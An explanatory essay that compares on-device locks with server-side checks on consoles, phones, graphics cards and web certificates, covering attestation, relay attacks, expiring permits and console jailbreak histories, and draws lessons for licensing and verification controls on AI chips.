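# Server Checks and Local Locks: Which Hardware Restrictions Held Longer, and What This Means for AI Chips

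## Local locks and server checks: how each works

Makers of phones, games consoles, software and computer chips often limit how a product can be used after it is sold, including which programs it runs, which copies of a game it accepts, or who may use it. Some of these restrictions work entirely inside the device, while others depend on an answer from a remote server that the maker runs. One machine can have both kinds. In 2009 Microsoft suspended a number of Xbox 360 consoles from its online service, Xbox Live, because their owners had modified them to play pirated discs. Game Developer (2009) reported that the owners lost every online feature but could still play the pirated discs offline.

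A *local lock* is a restriction that the device checks and enforces without outside contact. A *server check* is any restriction whose outcome depends on an answer from a computer the owner does not control. On some Xbox 360s, the owners had beaten the local lock, but the server check still held. Designers of controls on AI chips must now choose between the two, and they can learn from the long record of consoles, phones and software.

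### The parts

Both kinds of restriction depend on digital signatures. The maker keeps a private key *sk* and gives out a matching public key *pk*. The maker computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) for a file *m*, and anyone can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the holder of *sk* signed exactly that file. A device needs only *pk* to check signatures, so an owner who takes the device apart and reads out *pk* still cannot sign anything new.

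Secure boot applies this check to start-up. A small program in read-only memory verifies the signature on the next program before running it, that program verifies the one after, and so on up to the operating system. Nobody can alter the first program after manufacture, which protects it from tampering but also prevents the manufacturer from fixing it. Somebody published the PlayStation 5's boot-memory keys at the end of 2025. According to Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped*, researchers said that Sony could not simply patch the consoles already sold, though the leak alone did not unlock them.

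A *device key* is a secret stored inside a device that the device uses to prove its identity to someone else. The maker vouches for the key with a certificate, the maker's own signing key is certified in turn, and the chain ends at a root key that the checking party already trusts. The proof is reliable only if the device key stays secret. Google's guide for Android developers, *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, explains that on phones without the right hardware, Android signs with a key written into its public source code, so an attacker could have produced the same signature.

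*Attestation* is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running, which a remote party called the *verifier* checks. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives a layered example in which each program in the start-up chain records a measurement of the next before starting it. The verifier then compares those measurements with the values it expects. Secure boot would refuse to start an altered operating system, but a device that only measures will start it and report the change, leaving another party to refuse it. Google tells developers never to run the verification on the phone, because a compromised phone could also corrupt the result.

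Revoking a key means withdrawing trust from it. Google publishes a list of revoked and suspended Android keys and says it usually adds leaked keys within several days, though it may wait if the affected phones can safely receive new ones. A phone with a revoked key still makes calls and runs programs, and the revocation affects its owner only when they use services that check the list. Phones that launch with Android 16 receive their keys remotely instead of at the factory, which lets Google revoke a single phone's key.

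### One request under four arrangements

Suppose an owner puts a game into a console and presses start.

Under a local lock, the console reads the disc, checks its signature, and either runs the game or stops. The maker approves the disc in advance by signing it. The console then does the whole check in the owner's home, and nobody outside learns of the request. The owner therefore possesses every part that must be defeated to bypass the lock. Bypassing it is called jailbreaking, which *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation* (Hawking, 2026) defines as gaining root access, or full control of the system, so that the device does things its operating system prevents. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking such controls unless an exemption applies.

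A maker can tighten a local lock after the sale without any server. Some new PlayStation 5 discs run only on the latest firmware, the console's built-in system software. The discs often carry the required update, and an owner can also download it from PlayStation's website without connecting the console to the internet, as Barker noted in *PS5's War Against Jailbreaks Triggers Fresh Wave of Criticism* (2026).

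An *expiring permit* is a signed permission that lets a device or program run until a set date. When the owner of a games console starts a game, the console looks for a valid permit. If it finds none, it contacts the maker's server, which checks the account and, if it is in order, signs a short file naming the device and an end date. The console verifies the signature, compares the date with its own clock and starts the game. It needs no further contact until the date passes. The maker therefore decides whether to renew the permit, while the console enforces it between renewals and when it expires. Reports in 2026 described Sony imposing a similar system on digital PlayStation 5 games, with an online check every 30 days, but the actual rule was less strict, according to Notebookcheck's *Insider thinks the PlayStation DRM may brick jailbroken PS5s to counter piracy*. Birkholz and colleagues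 describe a stricter mechanism from computer security, in which a timer in a protected part of a machine forces a restart unless fresh proof of the machine's health keeps arriving.

Each scheduled contact between device and verifier is a *check-in*, and the absence of an expected one is *silence*, whatever the cause. A designer has to choose in advance what happens after silence, and that choice also affects honest users who have done nothing to avoid a check. For example, when Ubisoft Connect, the game publisher Ubisoft's online service, went down over a weekend in July 2026, the offline mode of its newest Assassin's Creed game also failed, as Devine reported in *Players criticize Ubisoft after Assassin's Creed Black Flag Resynced offline mode failure* (2026).

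In the third arrangement, the *gated service*, something of value reaches the device only over the network, so the server can withhold it. When the owner starts an online match, the console identifies itself and the maker's server checks for a *ban*, a lasting refusal to serve that device or account. The server opens the session only if it finds no ban. The maker both decides and enforces on its own equipment, so it doesn't need the console's cooperation. According to Wccftech's *Nintendo Swiftly Wields the Ban Hammer Against Switch 2 Flashcart Users*, a banned Nintendo Switch 2 remains usable, but its owner can no longer play online, buy from Nintendo's shop, download updates or redeem Game-Key Cards, which are cartridges that hold a download key instead of the game.

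A server check leaves the decision to ban a console entirely with the maker. *Did Nintendo Ban Your Switch 2 This Weekend?* (Parreno, 2026) reports that several Switch 2 owners found their consoles banned over a weekend in September 2026, though many of them had not used an illicit cartridge. Nintendo's customer support blamed a server error, and the company withdrew the bans. Contracts tend to give the maker the same control. After the Xbox bans, the digital-rights group EFF pointed to a clause giving Microsoft "complete and sole discretion" over the running of Xbox Live.

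A server check gives less control when a device has to pass it only once. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wants to keep a machine-learning model secret from its own customers. The manufacturer's server releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only after the device passes attestation. From then on the model is in the customer's building, and its secrecy depends on a local lock, the protected part of the device.

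In the fourth arrangement, the server does part of the work. The same manufacturer could keep its model on its own server, accept questions over the network and send back only answers. An online game often works partly this way. The player presses a button, the console sends the input, the publisher's server computes who hit whom, and the console draws the result. The publisher can refuse to serve a player by not doing the computation. Modifying the console does not get around the refusal, because the console never contained that part of the game. An owner who wants to do without the publisher needs *server emulation*, an imitation server that gives the answers the device expects. The more the real server does, the harder it is to imitate.

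### Why "online" is not one category

Three of these arrangements involve a server and are commonly called "online" restrictions. They respond quite differently when an owner disconnects the device or tampers with it, which are the two easiest things to try.

| Arrangement | Owner disconnects the device | Owner breaks the device's own checks |
|---|---|---|
| Local lock | Lock works as before | Restriction gone |
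| Expiring permit | Device runs until the date, then stops | Device can run past the date |
| Gated service | Service lost; anything already delivered remains | Service still lost if the maker refuses it |
| Part of the work on the server | That part of the product lost | That part still missing until someone rebuilds it |

An expiring permit belongs with the local lock in the right-hand column. The device compares the permit's date with the clock using code or circuitry in the owner's hands, and an owner with full control of the device can skip that comparison just as they could skip a disc check. The server limits how long an *unmodified* device keeps working after the maker stops renewing its permit. This helps, particularly against thieves and buyers with no technical help, but it doesn't stop someone who has already defeated the enforcement. The leading proposals for AI chips work this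 way. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a module on each chip that would block it when a periodically renewed licence lapses. The paper notes that commercial versions of the technology are not typically built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

Makers also use server checks to get users to update local locks. In October 2026 Sony issued a PlayStation 5 firmware update meant to close off jailbreaks. Users who declined it reported that they could no longer reach PlayStation Network, Sony's online service, though they should still be able to jailbreak, according to GAMINGbible's *PS5 owners will lose access to PSN* (2026). Sony could not force the repaired lock onto a console that stayed offline, but it could deny online service to users who refused the update.

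### Measuring how well a restriction holds

*Time to break* is the time from a product's release to the first public defeat of its restriction. It is the easiest measure to find in old news reports, but it depends on what the reporter counts as a defeat. The PlayStation 5 went on sale in November 2020. Hackers unlocked a hidden debugging menu in 2021, and Notebookcheck's *The PlayStation 5 has been successfully jailbroken* treats that as a breakthrough toward the actual jailbreak, which came almost a year later. TechRadar's *The PS5 modding scene just had its gates thrown wide open* gives the time to break as two years.

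The share of devices that escape is the number whose owners actually get round the restriction, divided by the number in use. Few owners announce it, so writers usually use the share that *could* escape, which is only an upper limit. The first PlayStation 5 jailbreak was unstable and needed firmware 4.03 or, according to Notebookcheck, an older version. Another, which appeared around the start of October 2026, runs on versions 7.00 through 13.60. Sony had released 13.60 only in July, so most consoles without the very latest software were open to it, as Barker reported in *PS5 Jailbreaks Are Escalating at an Unprecedented Pace* (2026). The October jailbreak greatly increased the share of consoles at risk, but the console's time to break remained two years.

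An escaped device loses some uses and gains others, compared with one that its owner left alone. A jailbroken PlayStation 5 on old firmware cannot play *Marvel's Wolverine*, which needs a newer version, and the list of such games will grow, so the console becomes less useful for new games even if it never goes online. But hobbyists with AI tools needed only about a week to get emulators, programs that imitate other consoles, running on it, and it can also play PlayStation 2 discs (Shanklin, 2026, *A jailbroken PlayStation 5 can play PS2 discs*). Some owners may well prefer the escaped machine. Barker describes hobbyists rushing to buy consoles with the right old firmware, and suspects that this is part of the reason the retailer GameStop was asking up to $1,500 for a used PlayStation 5 Pro.

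This measure can differ between owners of the same device, because it depends on what each owner wanted from it. A 25-year-old player banned from Xbox Live in 2009 told the BBC's *Xbox user* feature that the console was "just about playing online". The ban took away nearly everything he wanted from the console, while an owner who only played alone, using copied discs, would hardly have noticed it.

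The measures can disagree because they depend on different people. The time to break depends on one skilled attacker. The share depends on whether ordinary owners can repeat the attack on the firmware they have, and the remaining value depends on how much of the product the maker still supplies. Tom's Guide's *Nintendo's Switch 2 hasn't even been available for 2 weeks* reports that within two weeks of the console's launch in June 2025, owners were using a cartridge that holds copied games, and Nintendo was already banning their consoles from its online services but not blocking offline play. According to Parreno, nobody had publicly jailbroken the console itself fifteen months after launch, and the cartridge still played only games made for the older Switch. The Switch 2's time to break is therefore under two weeks if measured by copied games for the older Switch, but more than fifteen months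 if measured by a public jailbreak of the console.

The most important measure depends on the restriction's purpose. A games publisher can tolerate a few thousand skilled hobbyists escaping early if most customers keep paying. But if the aim is to keep a capability from one determined, well-funded buyer, the value that buyer's devices keep after escaping matters far more than the average share of devices that escape.

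## What theory says a server can and cannot enforce

A server can refuse to send something. Any other control it has over a device depends on what the device does with the server's answer, and the owner has physical possession of the device. Most of the theory follows from this, though each step has conditions that matter in practice.

### Removing the device's own test

An owner with full control of a device can skip the date check in an expiring permit, and can ignore any yes-or-no answer from a server in the same way. Suppose a chip needs a server's permission to run. After the chip verifies the server's signed answer, a branch in its code or circuitry determines whether it runs or stops. The owner can't forge the answer, but they can change the branch so that the chip always runs. This change doesn't give them anything the server hasn't sent, so a server can restrict such an owner only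 by withholding something they need.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which a licence permits an AI chip to do a fixed amount of computation, a meter counts it, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. A signature prevents counterfeit licences, a rising serial number prevents reuse, and a device number prevents an owner from copying one chip's licence to another. The weak points are the meter and the throttle, because an owner who makes the meter undercount or gets around the throttle can run the chip beyond what the licence permits. According to the paper, researchers still need to work out how owners could circumvent throttles on current chips.

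The argument assumes that the owner can alter the device, which a designer can try to prevent. For example, a chip could erase the key it needs to start up whenever someone opens its enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues reserve the word "tamper-proof" for measures that defeat every relevant attacker, and call a measure "tamper-resistant" if it only makes the attack too expensive for some of them. They note that much of the existing research concerns smart cards and other low-power chips, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and any enclosure has to let the heat out. It is therefore more accurate to say that an owner can remove the test at some cost. That cost matters more if the owner has to pay it again for every chip. A software crack usually costs nothing to copy, but an attack with a microscope and a drill may not get much cheaper by the thousandth chip.

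Alternatively, the server could send something the device needs, such as a decryption key, instead of a yes or no. There is then no branch to remove, but the server keeps control only if the device needs something new each time. The same limit applies to the machine-learning model released after a single attestation.

### Fresh challenges and relayed answers

To withhold something from the right device, a verifier has to determine which device sent a request from messages alone. In a *replay*, an owner records the signed report that a console sends while its software is still original, then modifies the console and sends the recording, which has a genuine signature, at every later check-in.

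The usual defence is a fresh random challenge. The verifier picks a long random number *c* and sends it to the device. The device signs *c* together with *m*, the measurements of its software, and returns Sign(*dk*, (*c*, *m*)), where *dk* is its device key. The verifier checks that the signature is valid and that *c* is the number it just sent. A recording contains an old number, and if the numbers are 128 bits long, the chance that it matches the new one is 1 in 2¹²⁸.

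Dates can also show that an answer is recent, but less strictly. A website proves its identity with a certificate, and a browser can ask the issuer's server whether the certificate has been revoked. The server's signed answer stays valid for several days. *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post on the security blog ImperialViolet, explains that an attacker can save a favourable answer from before the revocation and keep presenting it until it expires. Dates also require a clock that both sides can trust, and many protected parts of processors lack one, according to Birkholz and colleagues. A challenge needs no clock on the device, but it proves only that the device signed after the challenge was sent. The measurements may be older than the signature, and the owner can change the software a moment later.

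A challenge does not stop a *relay*, in which the owner forwards the challenge to a different, honest device and returns that device's answer. The answer has a fresh number, a genuine signature and correct measurements, but the measurements describe the other device.

*Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Parno, 2008) describes the cuckoo attack, in which malware passes a check on one computer by forwarding it to another. In the paper's example, Alice wants to know whether her computer is clean before she types in her secrets. The computer contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a cheap security chip that signs reports about the software the computer has loaded. Malware intercepts her request and forwards it to a second computer, which the attacker owns and whose TPM reports the correct software. The TPM's certificate shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM, but not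 that this TPM is in Alice's computer. Alice therefore trusts her computer and types in her secrets, which the malware collects.

Parno put the problem into predicate logic. In his model, a TPM on a physically secure computer is trustworthy, and a trustworthy TPM makes its computer trustworthy. His sixth axiom is

CompSaysOn(*c*, *t*) → On(*t*, *c*),

which means that if computer *c* reports that TPM *t* is installed on it, then *t* really is. Once malware can make that report falsely, the axioms prove that Alice's computer is both trusted and untrusted. Parno concluded that the sixth axiom had to be replaced, because the others were part of the problem he was trying to solve.

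Disconnecting the computer from the network during the test doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker has the second TPM in hand and can extract its key and give it to the malware, which then answers without a network. Parno also rejected measuring distance by signal delay, at least for the TPMs of the time, which took half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to circle the earth about four times.

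Parno thought a dedicated socket wired straight to the TPM would be safest, but computer makers would have to agree on a new connector. An ordinary USB socket isn't safe, because its traffic passes through software that the malware controls. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) extends this objection to any input device without a direct line to the trusted hardware. Of the remedies that manufacturers might adopt, Parno preferred printing a fingerprint of the TPM's key for the user to type into a separate checking device. He also considered having a third party certify which TPM is in which computer, but the third party would then have to solve the same problem.

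All of these remedies need an honest person at the machine, such as Alice, who wants the right answer. A console owner with pirated games or a company hiding chips from a regulator wants the wrong answer and would willingly copy a label from another machine. An inspector could take Alice's place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors could count the chips in data centres and install cameras to check that they stay there, which requires access to the building but no new technology.

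Unlike Alice, a maker can record every device's key at the factory. If the verifier challenges each chip separately and accepts only that chip's key, one honest chip can't answer for a hundred others. Some attestation schemes give up this protection to preserve privacy. Parno points out that Direct Anonymous Attestation, which hides which TPM signed a report, leaves the cuckoo attack open. The key also doesn't show where the chip is or which computer it is serving, and if the owner extracts the key, a copy can answer from anywhere. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security issue for chips that report their location.

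Later researchers have tried to tie the answer to a particular machine. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a proposal that checks first that a genuine security module exists, and then, which is harder, that it is inside the device in question. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second check for rented cloud computers whose processors keep a customer's data encrypted. The processor's attestation shows what code is running but not where, so the design also requires a report from a TPM that the cloud company has certified as its own. The two reports cover some of the same software measurements, and in the stricter version the processor's report also contains a fingerprint of the key that signs the TPM's report. If the reports come from different machines, they don't match. *PRA-TLS* (2026) uses a key that only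 components on the same machine can derive. One component encrypts the challenge with this key, and decryption fails if the owner has forwarded the challenge to another machine.

These designs assume that whoever holds the hardware is trustworthy. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company won't physically attack its own servers, because it would lose more in reputation than it could gain. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which has an organisation vouch for its own machines, doesn't try to defend against attackers who can physically reach them. Trusting the operator is reasonable for a bank renting a server, but not for a regulator who suspects the data centre's operator.

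### What silence tells a verifier

An owner who can't give a false answer can still refuse to answer. Browser designers have dealt with this problem for years, because a browser that checks whether a certificate has been revoked often gets no reply. Refusing the connection in that case is called hard-fail, and accepting it is called soft-fail.

Browsers mostly chose soft-fail, and ImperialViolet gives the reasons. Networks are unreliable. Hotel Wi-Fi, for example, often blocks the issuer's server until the guest has logged in, but the login page's own certificate needs checking. With hard-fail, anyone who knocked out one issuer's server would also take down many websites. *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (Chung, Lok and colleagues, 2018) recorded several outages among such servers over four months. *Incorporating OCSP Must-Staple into certificates* (APNIC, 2019) describes a case in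 which all requests to a server of the certificate company Comodo from test machines in Oregon, Sydney and Seoul failed for two hours, while requests from test machines elsewhere did not. Another 14 servers linked to Comodo failed at the same time. Somebody testing from elsewhere would have concluded that the fault lay with the machines whose requests failed.

An attacker who controls the connection can defeat soft-fail by blocking the revocation check. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Google's Chrome browser switched to receiving lists of revoked certificates through its regular updates. An attacker must then block the updates continuously from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking one check. But this helps little against a device's own owner, who can easily keep it offline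 for a year.

A chip's failure to report is still evidence that it has been diverted, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many undiverted chips have also failed to report. In a hypothetical example, a verifier monitors 10,000 chips. One day, 100 fail to report because of maintenance or network faults, and 5 because someone has diverted them. The chance that a given chip that hasn't reported is a diverted one is 5/105, or just under 5%. If all but 3 of the undiverted chips have reported two weeks later, the chance rises to 5/8, or about 63%. Waiting makes the verifier more certain, but the diverted chips keep working in the meantime. Waiting doesn't help with sites that keep their machines permanently offline, which O'Gara and colleagues say many leading AI developers are seeking to do for security.

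Some attacks have the side effect of stopping a device from checking in. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) notes that an intrusive physical attack takes a device offline for an appreciable time. An attacker who measures the device's electrical signals from outside may not need to interrupt it. A company that wants to cheat secretly will avoid missing check-ins and has more reason to attempt a relay, while a government that doesn't mind being caught can simply disconnect.

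O'Gara and colleagues suggest that when a chip answers a location test too slowly to rule out a forbidden country, the regulator could assume the chip is there. Applying the same rule to chips that don't answer at all would remove the advantage of not answering, but every network fault would then count against an honest owner. Sending an inspector instead would be slower but less harsh.

### How long a permit should last

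With an expiring permit, the designer decides in advance how long a silent device can keep running. Suppose a permit lasts *L* days, the device renews it only when it runs out, and contact ends at a random moment. Every point in the cycle is equally likely, so the time left is spread evenly between 0 and *L*, and its average is

(1/*L*) ∫₀ᴸ *x* d*x* = *L*/2.

The average applies to a thief who takes a machine without knowing when it last renewed. An owner who plans to disconnect will do so right after a renewal and get the maximum of *L* days.

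Shorter permits reduce both figures but require more renewals, and each renewal can fail even when the user has done nothing wrong. The last column below is based on 10,000 compliant devices and an invented failure rate of one renewal in a thousand. The 14-day row matches the length of permits that Denuvo, a copy-protection system for PC games, has used.

| Permit length | Average further running | Maximum | Renewals per device per year | Honest stoppages per year |
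|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 4 | 41 |
| 14 days | 7 days | 14 days | 26 | 261 |
| 6 days | 3 days | 6 days | 61 | 608 |
| 1 day | half a day | 1 day | 365 | 3,650 |

Designers can avoid most of these stoppages by renewing early. If permits last *L* days and a device renews every *r* days, an honest owner can keep working through any outage shorter than *L* − *r* days. But a dishonest owner who disconnects at a random moment has *L* − *r*/2 days left on average, and never less than *L* − *r*. With 30-day permits and daily renewal, the honest owner can survive a 29-day outage and the dishonest one gets about 29.5 days. Any grace period helps both owners, because the device can't distinguish an outage from a deliberate disconnection.

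*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) analyzes this trade-off for shared files. A computer keeps a local copy of a file for a fixed term, during which the server will not change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer becomes unreachable, the server must wait for the term to end before changing the file. Shorter terms reduce this wait but require more frequent checks. In the paper's model, a ten-second term cut checking traffic to 10% of what it would be with a check at every use, and much longer terms saved little more.

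Web certificates have also moved towards shorter lifetimes. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* (2026) gives 90 days as the issuer's default and six days as an option, and industry rules will cap all certificates at 47 days from March 2029. Let's Encrypt initially chose 90 days because website owners could still renew by hand, and it became comfortable with shorter terms as automatic renewal spread. ISRG, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, argues that short lifetimes reduce the need for revocation, which has been unreliable.

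Both examples suggest that renewal can work, but they give little evidence that a licence can be enforced against a chip's owner. Gray and Cheriton assumed that computers might crash but would otherwise follow the protocol. A browser rejects an expired certificate to protect its user, whereas a restricted chip has to enforce the date against its owner, who may be able to remove the check or set back the clock. Licences that limit the amount of computation, as in the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, don't need a clock, but they do need a meter that the owner can't alter. An owner who disconnected the chip from the server could then use the remaining allowance as slowly as they liked.

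### The owner's choice

An owner who can escape may still choose not to. Let *S* be the value of the service that the server can withhold, *B* the benefit of the forbidden use, and *p* the chance that cheating while connected leads to a ban. These values exclude anything the owner keeps in every case, such as the ability to play purchased discs. Complying is worth *S*, cheating while connected is worth *S* + *B* − *pS*, and cheating offline is worth *B*. The threat of a ban deters cheating only if *pS* exceeds *B*.

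The figures in this table are invented and are in dollars over the life of one device. The chance of a ban is 50% for the consoles and 90% for the chip.

| | Console, mostly online player | Console, solo player | AI chip, maker withholds only updates and support |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* | 300 | 50 | 2,000 |
| *B* | 100 | 100 | 40,000 |
| Comply | 300 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Cheat while connected | 250 | 125 | 40,200 |
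| Cheat offline | 100 | 100 | 40,000 |

The online player complies, and would do so at any chance of a ban above one in three. The solo player cheats, and better detection wouldn't change that, because *B* is larger than *S*. The chip's owner is in the solo player's position, but *B* exceeds *S* by a much wider margin.

In this simple model, cheating offline is never better than cheating while connected, since a banned owner loses only the service that an offline owner has already given up. Real owners have other reasons to disconnect. One is the further loss, *D*, that they face if the verifier catches them, such as a fine or the end of future chip supplies. Cheating while connected is then worth *S* + *B* − *p*(*S* + *D*). If *D* is $100,000, the owner would lose $49,800 by cheating while connected but would still gain $40,000 by cheating offline. A harsher penalty that depends on the chip's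 own reports would therefore lead this owner to cheat offline instead of complying.

An expiring permit changes the result because it lets the server withhold more. Suppose the chip's permitted work is worth $60,000 over four years. If the chip stops without a permit, *S* rises to $62,000 and *pS* to $55,800, which exceeds *B*. An owner who disconnects just after renewing a 30-day permit gets only one month of permitted and forbidden work, worth about $2,050 in total. The owner therefore complies, provided the chip really stops. If the owner can remove the permit test at a cost of *K* per chip, cheating offline is worth $100,000 − *K*, which beats compliance when *K* is below $38,000.

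The model can't provide values for *K* or *p*, and it doesn't account for how long an attack takes to develop. It also treats each owner separately, although one person can lower *K* for everyone else by publishing a method. Parno's proof similarly shows that a relay is possible but not how many people could manage one. O'Gara and colleagues note that the security components an AI chip designer would reuse were built against different attackers and still need rigorous testing. Evidence of how often and how quickly attackers succeed can only come from devices that people have had a reason to attack.

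## Device locks that needed no server: how long they held

The locks on four games consoles and one family of graphics cards held for periods ranging from less than a month to more than twelve years. People have had a strong reason to attack consoles. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), which summarises a talk by the Microsoft engineer Tony Chen, explains that makers sell consoles at a loss and earn the money back on games. They therefore need to stop copied games, and have to treat the console's owner as the attacker.

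### The original Xbox, PlayStation 3 and Switch

Early disc consoles such as the first PlayStation checked only that a disc was genuine, then ran whatever was on it, as Prado explains in *Breaking the console*, a history of console security. The original Xbox, released in 2001, was one of the first major home consoles to check the software itself. It used an early form of secure boot, in which start-up code hidden inside one of its chips decrypted the next program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then checked the signature on each game.

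The hidden code had to travel unencrypted from that chip to the processor. In 2002 the researcher Andrew "bunnie" Huang described how he had intercepted it with custom-built equipment. Researchers could then work out the decryption key and write replacement start-up code. Microsoft could not alter the code inside chips it had already sold.

Attackers later found a method that needed no special equipment. Several Xbox games failed to check the length of the data in a saved game, so a specially made save file could take over the game. Because Xbox games ran with the same privileges as the kernel, this gave the attacker control of the console. The games' signatures were still genuine, since a signature shows only that the maker approved a program, and an approved program can still contain mistakes.

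The PlayStation 3 (2006) ran only software that Sony had signed. Sony used a signature method called ECDSA, which needs a fresh secret number *k* for every signature. In simplified form, the signature on a file is

*s* = (*z* + *r* · *sk*) / *k*,

where *z* is a number computed from the file, *r* is a public number derived from *k*, and *sk* is the maker's private key. (The arithmetic is modular, meaning that numbers wrap round at a fixed limit.) Sony used the same *k* every time. Two signatures then share the same *r*, and subtracting one from the other removes the private key:

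*s*₁ − *s*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / *k*.

Everything here except *k* is public, so anyone can solve for *k* and substitute it into the first equation to get *sk*. A research group called fail0verflow revealed the mistake in December 2010, about four years after the console's release. Another researcher, George Hotz, then published the key, which let anyone sign software as Sony. Sony sued him and later settled. It couldn't easily revoke the key, because its consoles relied on it from start-up.

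On the first Nintendo Switch (2017), secure boot began with code in the boot memory of an Nvidia processor. In 2018 Kate Temkin and the ReSwitched team disclosed that the code's recovery mode accepted more data over USB than it had room to store. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory, which let an owner run their own code before any signature check. Nintendo corrected the flaw in later hardware, but every Switch with the original chip remains vulnerable.

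None of these attackers had to break the mathematics of signatures. Tsang argues in *Requirements Framework for Video Game Console Security* that most console exploits come from oversights in implementing a sound design. This should not reassure designers much, because even a sound design has to be implemented by people who make mistakes, sometimes at another company.

### Nvidia's hash-rate limiter

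In early 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards in large numbers to earn Ethereum. Their income depended on the hash rate, the number of mining calculations the cards made per second. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that Nvidia would make its new GeForce RTX 3060 less attractive to miners. The card's driver, the software a computer uses to operate it, would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half. Nvidia would sell miners a separate line of cards. Of the five cases, this one most resembles a restriction on AI chips, because Nvidia was trying to slow one kind of work on a processor that could do many kinds.

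The GeForce RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, Nvidia told reporters that the card's mining limiter was "not just a driver thing", because the driver, the chip and the firmware had to complete a secure handshake. The card accepted only drivers that Nvidia had signed.

In March Nvidia itself released a test driver for developers that contained internal code switching the limiter off in some configurations. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, pointed out that the card accepted the driver because its signature was genuine. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies, and it had no expiry date. If the card had required an expiring permit for each driver, Nvidia could have let this driver's permit lapse.

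The mistake did not unlock every card. The driver worked only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. It also still checked for other signs of a mining machine, such as a narrow connection between the card and the computer. But the first version of the limiter had worked for "less than a month", according to Smith (2021) in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*.

Nvidia's repair applied only to new cards. Cards shipped from mid-May would not run with the faulty driver and needed a newer one. Smith guessed that Nvidia had blown tiny fuses in the chip, a permanent change that would make it reject older firmware. Nvidia also extended the limiter to RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, but only to newly made ones, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*.

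The limiter had cut the hash rate to about 50%, but outsiders then weakened it in stages. In August 2021 the mining program NBMiner restored the rate to about 70% of full speed, according to *NiceHash Officially Cracks NVIDIA LHR Limiter On Windows, Linux Platforms*. Another program used the card's unused capacity to mine a second currency. Early in 2022 a group called Lapsus$, which had broken into Nvidia's systems, claimed to be selling a bypass and threatened to publish the limiter's algorithm unless Nvidia removed the restriction, as Sims reported in *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm*.

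The mining company NiceHash announced on 7 May 2022 that its software could fully unlock some of the cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). This was a little over 14 months after the first limited card went on sale. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* describes a test in which an RTX 3080 Ti went from 77 million calculations a second to about 109 million. NiceHash soon got two newer models with a revised limiter to 90% of full speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

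By then the unlock was worth much less. In March 2021 an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day, so a miner who found one at its list price of $329 could recover the cost in about 66 days. In May 2022 a 3080 Ti earned around $3.50 a day and would have needed nearly a year to pay for itself, but Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining about four months later, on 15 September. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reports that Nvidia removed the limiter soon afterwards.

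The limiter outlasted most of the demand it was meant to restrain, although miners could get around much of it from August 2021. A collapse in that demand helped, and a designer can't count on that happening.

### The Xbox One

A lock can hold for years even when the device is in its owner's hands. Trent (2019), in *The Power of Physical Access*, a conference talk that drew on the Switch, argued that console protections always fail in the end, even against attackers with almost no money. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, agreed that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, but said that the Xbox One had by then gone almost six years without anyone doing so.

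The Xbox One went on sale on 22 November 2013. According to 3mdeb, Microsoft aimed to make an attack cost the owner more than the price of ten games, or about $600. The designers trusted only the main chip, whose features were too small for an owner to modify at a sensible price. They assumed that the owner could read or fake everything else, including the disk and the working memory, so the console kept games encrypted even in memory. Each decryption key was available only during the stage of start-up that needed it, and fuses in the chip stopped the owner from going back to older software.

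Microsoft could update all of the Xbox One's software except the roughly 19 kilobytes of code in the boot memory of a small security processor inside the main chip. Each version of the updatable software used different keys, so an attacker who broke one could not automatically decrypt the next, according to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026). Attackers had beaten the previous console, the Xbox 360, in 2011 by disturbing its processor as it compared two values, so that it skipped the comparison. To defend against this kind of attack, the Xbox One's boot code inserted random delays to make its timing hard to predict, gave no debugging output, and confined parts of the start-up code to their own areas of memory.

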